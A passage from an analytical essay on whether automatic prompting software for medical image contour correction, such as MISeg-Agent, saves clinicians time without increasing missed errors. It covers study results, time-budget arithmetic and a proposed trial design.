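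The averages may also hide some very poor results. In the main study, three participants each corrected all 120 cases with the full system, and the mean Dice across these 360 sessions was 0.943. For one set of 39 pancreas scans, mean Dice rose from 0.912 with the automatic mask to 0.931 after review, but the standard deviation rose from 0.021 to 0.180. These figures could result if about four of the 117 sessions had a Dice near zero and the rest averaged about 0.97. An and colleagues don't report the worst cases, so this is only one possible explanation. If it is right, the participants approved nearly empty masks, which a clinician could easily notice.

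The participants were researchers, not practising clinicians. The table shows what they did in the main study.

| Participant | Acceptances | Rejections | Share accepted | Slices confirmed | Final Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral researcher | 126 | 327 | 28% | 741 | 0.957 |
| Doctoral student | 103 | 427 | 19% | 654 | 0.947 |
| Undergraduate | 232 | 191 | 55% | 734 | 0.925 |
| **All** | **461** | **945** | **33%** | **2,129** | **0.943** |

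Participants rejected about two suggestions for every one they accepted, though some decisions covered several clicks at once. Each rejection took time without changing the mask. The undergraduate, who had little experience of medical images, accepted the largest share of suggestions and had the lowest final Dice score. This is consistent with automation bias or lack of knowledge, but with only one person at each experience level, it could also be chance.

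Participants spent an average of 35 seconds per session on recorded review and editing. An and colleagues compare this with times from other studies, including *IMVS* (2026), in which outlining a case from one liver dataset took 73.5 minutes by hand and 47.6 minutes when the annotator copied contours between slices and edited them. But those annotators drew new outlines, whereas MISeg-Agent's users started with a liver mask whose Dice was already about 0.97. The 35 seconds also exclude any time outside the logged intervals. An and colleagues state that they did not run a controlled comparison of time, so the study provides no estimate of how much time the system saves.

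### How much the reviewers looked at

Across the 360 sessions, participants confirmed 2,129 of 92,160 slices, or 2.3%. That figure understates how much they checked, because many slices did not contain the organ. The organ appeared on an average of 96 slices per scan, and participants confirmed about six, which is closer to 6% of the relevant slices. They may also have glanced at others without confirming them.

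The Royal College of Radiologists recommends viewing three planes. At three seconds a slice, looking at all 96 slices in just one plane would take 4.8 minutes, eight times as long as the average session. A participant who spent an average session scrolling through the whole organ would have had only about a third of a second per slice, and no time left to judge suggestions or edit.

Much of any work saved by a system like this may therefore come from people looking at less. That could be reasonable if the system reliably directs them to the errors. But a high average Dice score cannot show that it does, and the study did not plant errors or count the clinically relevant errors that remained.

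The diagnosis network's limited accuracy is a reason for caution. An and colleagues trained three versions and compared the voxels each marked as wrong with the voxels that were wrong. The best version had a Dice of 0.65, averaged over missing and excess tissue. Another version, trained on masks from one of the more accurate models, scored 0.68 for excess tissue but only 0.44 for missing tissue. These scores don't directly measure how many errors the network finds, since marking half of an error may be enough to draw a reviewer's attention to it. Still, An and colleagues report that the network became less reliable as masks improved and the remaining errors grew smaller. Small errors are the ones a reviewer would most need help with in a good commercial contour.

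### How a system can repeat its own error

MISeg-Agent tries out a click before using it, but this check relies on the same diagnosis that produced the click, so it is not independent.

Suppose a tumour bulges from the surface of the liver, and the first mask correctly includes it. The diagnosis network was trained on few livers of this shape and marks the bulge as excess tissue. Software places a negative click there, and nnInteractive removes the bulge. The click passes the check because the removed voxels were ones the diagnosis had marked as excess. The user sees a smooth liver, an error map that supports the change and a suggestion marked as accepted, all of which result from the network's wrong diagnosis.

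An independent check could catch some of these mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 suggestions are wrong. A checker that detects 80% of wrong suggestions, whatever caused them, would let four through. But if 15 of the 20 come from a faulty diagnosis that the checker also relies on, it would miss all 15. Even if it caught four of the other five, 16 wrong suggestions would get through.

The check has no effect on errors that the diagnosis misses, because the software generates no click for them. A busy reviewer might take an empty list of suggestions as proof that the mask is correct, although the system does not treat it that way.

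An and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the diagnosis can carry over into the screening, and that clicks that work separately may not work together. The user therefore has to preview the combined result. Zhu recommends a separate monitor with fixed settings, calibrated on data that the adapting system has not used. This monitor would be more independent, though an unfamiliar scanner could still cause it to make errors.

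### A time budget

If clinicians still inspect every contour, automatic prompting can save at most the time they spend editing. Suppose a clinician spends nine minutes on a case, five inspecting the contours and four editing them. Removing all the editing would save four minutes, or 44%. The actual saving would be smaller, because the clinician would also have to judge the software's suggestions and recheck whatever those suggestions changed.

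Let $E$ be the current editing time and $r$ the share of it that automatic prompts remove. Let $S$ be the number of suggestions, $j$ the time to judge each one, and $K$ the time to recheck the slices they changed. Then

$$\text{time saved}=rE-Sj-K$$

Inspection time does not appear in the formula because it is the same with and without the prompts.

The table applies this to a familiar scanner and an unfamiliar one, where the first contours are worse and more of the suggestions are wrong. The inputs are illustrative. Judging a suggestion takes 15 seconds. Each case has four suggestions on the familiar scanner, close to the 3.9 decisions per session in the MISeg-Agent study, and 12 on the unfamiliar one. Times in the table are in minutes.

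| Step | Familiar, brush only | Familiar, automatic prompts | Unfamiliar, brush only | Unfamiliar, automatic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting every contour | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Judging suggestions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Editing by hand | 4 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Rechecking prompted changes | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **9** | **7.5** | **12** | **14.5** |

On the familiar scanner, the prompts cut editing from four minutes to one but save only 1.5 minutes overall. On the unfamiliar scanner, they add 2.5 minutes. A department would save an average of 0.7 minutes per case if 20% of its scans came from the unfamiliar scanner, and would lose time if more than 37.5% did.

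The last column assumes that the suggestions get much worse on a new scanner, which may be too pessimistic. Mody's pencil saved time on scans from an unfamiliar clinic, but a person decided where to scribble. No study has yet measured clinicians' time with automatic prompts on a new scanner.

Now suppose reviewers on the familiar scanner inspect only the slices the software recommends, which cuts inspection from five minutes to one. The total falls by 5.5 minutes to 3.5. Four of the minutes saved come from inspecting fewer slices, and only 1.5 come from better correction. A study that reported only the total would make the prompts appear far more useful than they were.

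### How both time and missed errors could fall

There is also a good case that automation could reduce checking work without increasing the risk to patients. Reviewers already miss errors without such software, including errors planted in the OSAIRIS evaluation. Full inspection by a tired person is an imperfect standard, and software that improves the first contour and directs the reviewer's attention to the right places might do better.

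Better first masks leave clinicians with fewer repairs, however they review the masks. *Opportunistic Promptable Segmentation* (Church, 2026) describes SAM2CT, a model that takes as prompts the arrows, lines and measurements radiologists already add to scans in routine work, so nobody has to make an extra click. In 60 oncology cases, radiologists judged that 62% of the resulting masks needed no change, 25% needed minor changes and 13% needed major ones. They still had to look at every mask to decide this, and Church doesn't compare how long the work took.

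Suppose that 1,000 cases contain 100 relevant errors and that reviewers miss 20 of them. Better first masks reduce the errors to 60, and software flags 48 of these. Reviewers miss 10% of the flagged errors, or about five. If they still miss 20% of the other 12, they miss about seven errors in total. Even if they trust the software so much that they miss 60% of the unflagged errors, the total is 12, still well below 20.

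On an unfamiliar scanner, the same habits could lead reviewers to miss more errors. Suppose the number of errors rises to 150 and the software flags only 60 of them. If reviewers miss 10% of the flagged errors and 60% of the others, they miss 60 in total, twice the 30 they would miss at their original rate of 20%. So whether the software reduces missed errors depends largely on how well its flags work on new scans and how carefully people check where there are no flags.

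A department could also use the time saved on editing to protect patients. The minute and a half saved on a familiar scanner in the time budget could be used for a second look at the slices closest to the target or, in online adaptive radiotherapy, to shorten the patient's wait on the couch.

There is more direct, though limited, evidence that the type of work changes. MISeg-Agent's users spent part of their time rejecting suggestions, Mody's users often scrolled through more slices, and Dong and colleagues' radiologist lost time clicking. A junior colleague could handle the prompts, as Dong and colleagues propose for annotation. That would reduce the senior clinician's editing, but somebody would still have to approve the contours, and total staff time might not fall.

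### A trial that could settle the question

No published study has combined clinicians, automatic prompts, planted errors and an unfamiliar scanner in one comparison. Such a trial could use cases in which treatment has finished, so that no patient would be at risk. It should recruit people from several hospitals, with different levels of experience, who check contours in their daily work.

All participants would start from the same automatic contours and use one of three methods:

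- **Brush.** The clinician finds and corrects errors with the usual editing tools.
- **Human prompts.** The clinician finds the errors and corrects them with clicks or scribbles.
- **Automatic prompts.** Software suggests the corrections, and the clinician accepts, changes or rejects them.

Comparing the first two methods shows the effect of a faster editing tool, and comparing the last two shows what the automatic suggestions add. After enough practice with each method, every clinician would use all three in random order on different patients.

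Participants in all three groups would be told to inspect every slice. The viewing software would record which slices they opened and for how long, because people may follow this instruction less closely when they have suggestions to rely on. If the automatic method turns out to be safe, a second stage could separately measure the effect of letting clinicians skip unflagged slices.

Half of the scans would come from scanners and protocols represented in the software's training data, and half from others that were not used to train the segmentation model, the error detector or the prompt generator. Scanning a few people on both kinds of scanner within a short time would help separate the effect of the scanner from differences between patients.

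The planted errors should be realistic, as in a department's own test. Researchers would have to plant them before running the error detector, so that it responds to the altered contour as it would in use. Artificial errors may be easier for software to find than real ones, so experts should also contour a sample of the patients without seeing the software's version. Researchers could use cases without a planted error to measure how often people make a correct contour worse by following a suggestion.

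The study would time each case from opening to approval, including waiting for the software, judging suggestions and rechecking. The other main result would be the share of planted errors that remain. For each remaining error, the study would calculate the dose inside the correct contour. For heart MRI, the error in the ejection fraction could replace dose.

The number of planted errors depends on how large an increase in the miss rate the researchers want to rule out. If the true miss rate is $p$ with both methods and the largest acceptable increase is $\delta$, each method needs about

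$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

readings of a planted error. The two constants correspond to a 5% chance of wrongly passing a method whose miss rate is higher by $\delta$, and an 80% chance of passing one that is equally safe. With $p=0.20$ and $\delta=0.05$, this gives 792 readings. With $\delta=0.10$, it gives 198.

Suppose each case contains an average of two planted errors. With three methods and two groups of scanners, the stricter limit requires 2,376 case reviews. At 9 minutes for a familiar scan and 12 for an unfamiliar one, these would take about 416 hours, or 14 hours for each of 30 clinicians. The looser limit would require about 104 hours, but it could allow a method that raises the miss rate from 20% to nearly 30%. Differences in skill between clinicians would somewhat increase the number of reviews and hours needed.

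The researchers should decide in advance what counts as success. A reasonable rule would require a shorter total time and no unacceptable increase in missed errors, judged separately for familiar and unfamiliar scanners. If the automatic method passed only on familiar scanners, a department could use it only on those. If clinicians worked faster but opened fewer slices and missed more errors, the software would have saved time but made checking worse. If editing time fell but total time stayed the same, the software would have changed clinicians' work without reducing it.

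Participants should repeat the test after several months of routine use, because a clinician who rejects two of every three suggestions in the first week may accept nearly all of them by the end of the year.
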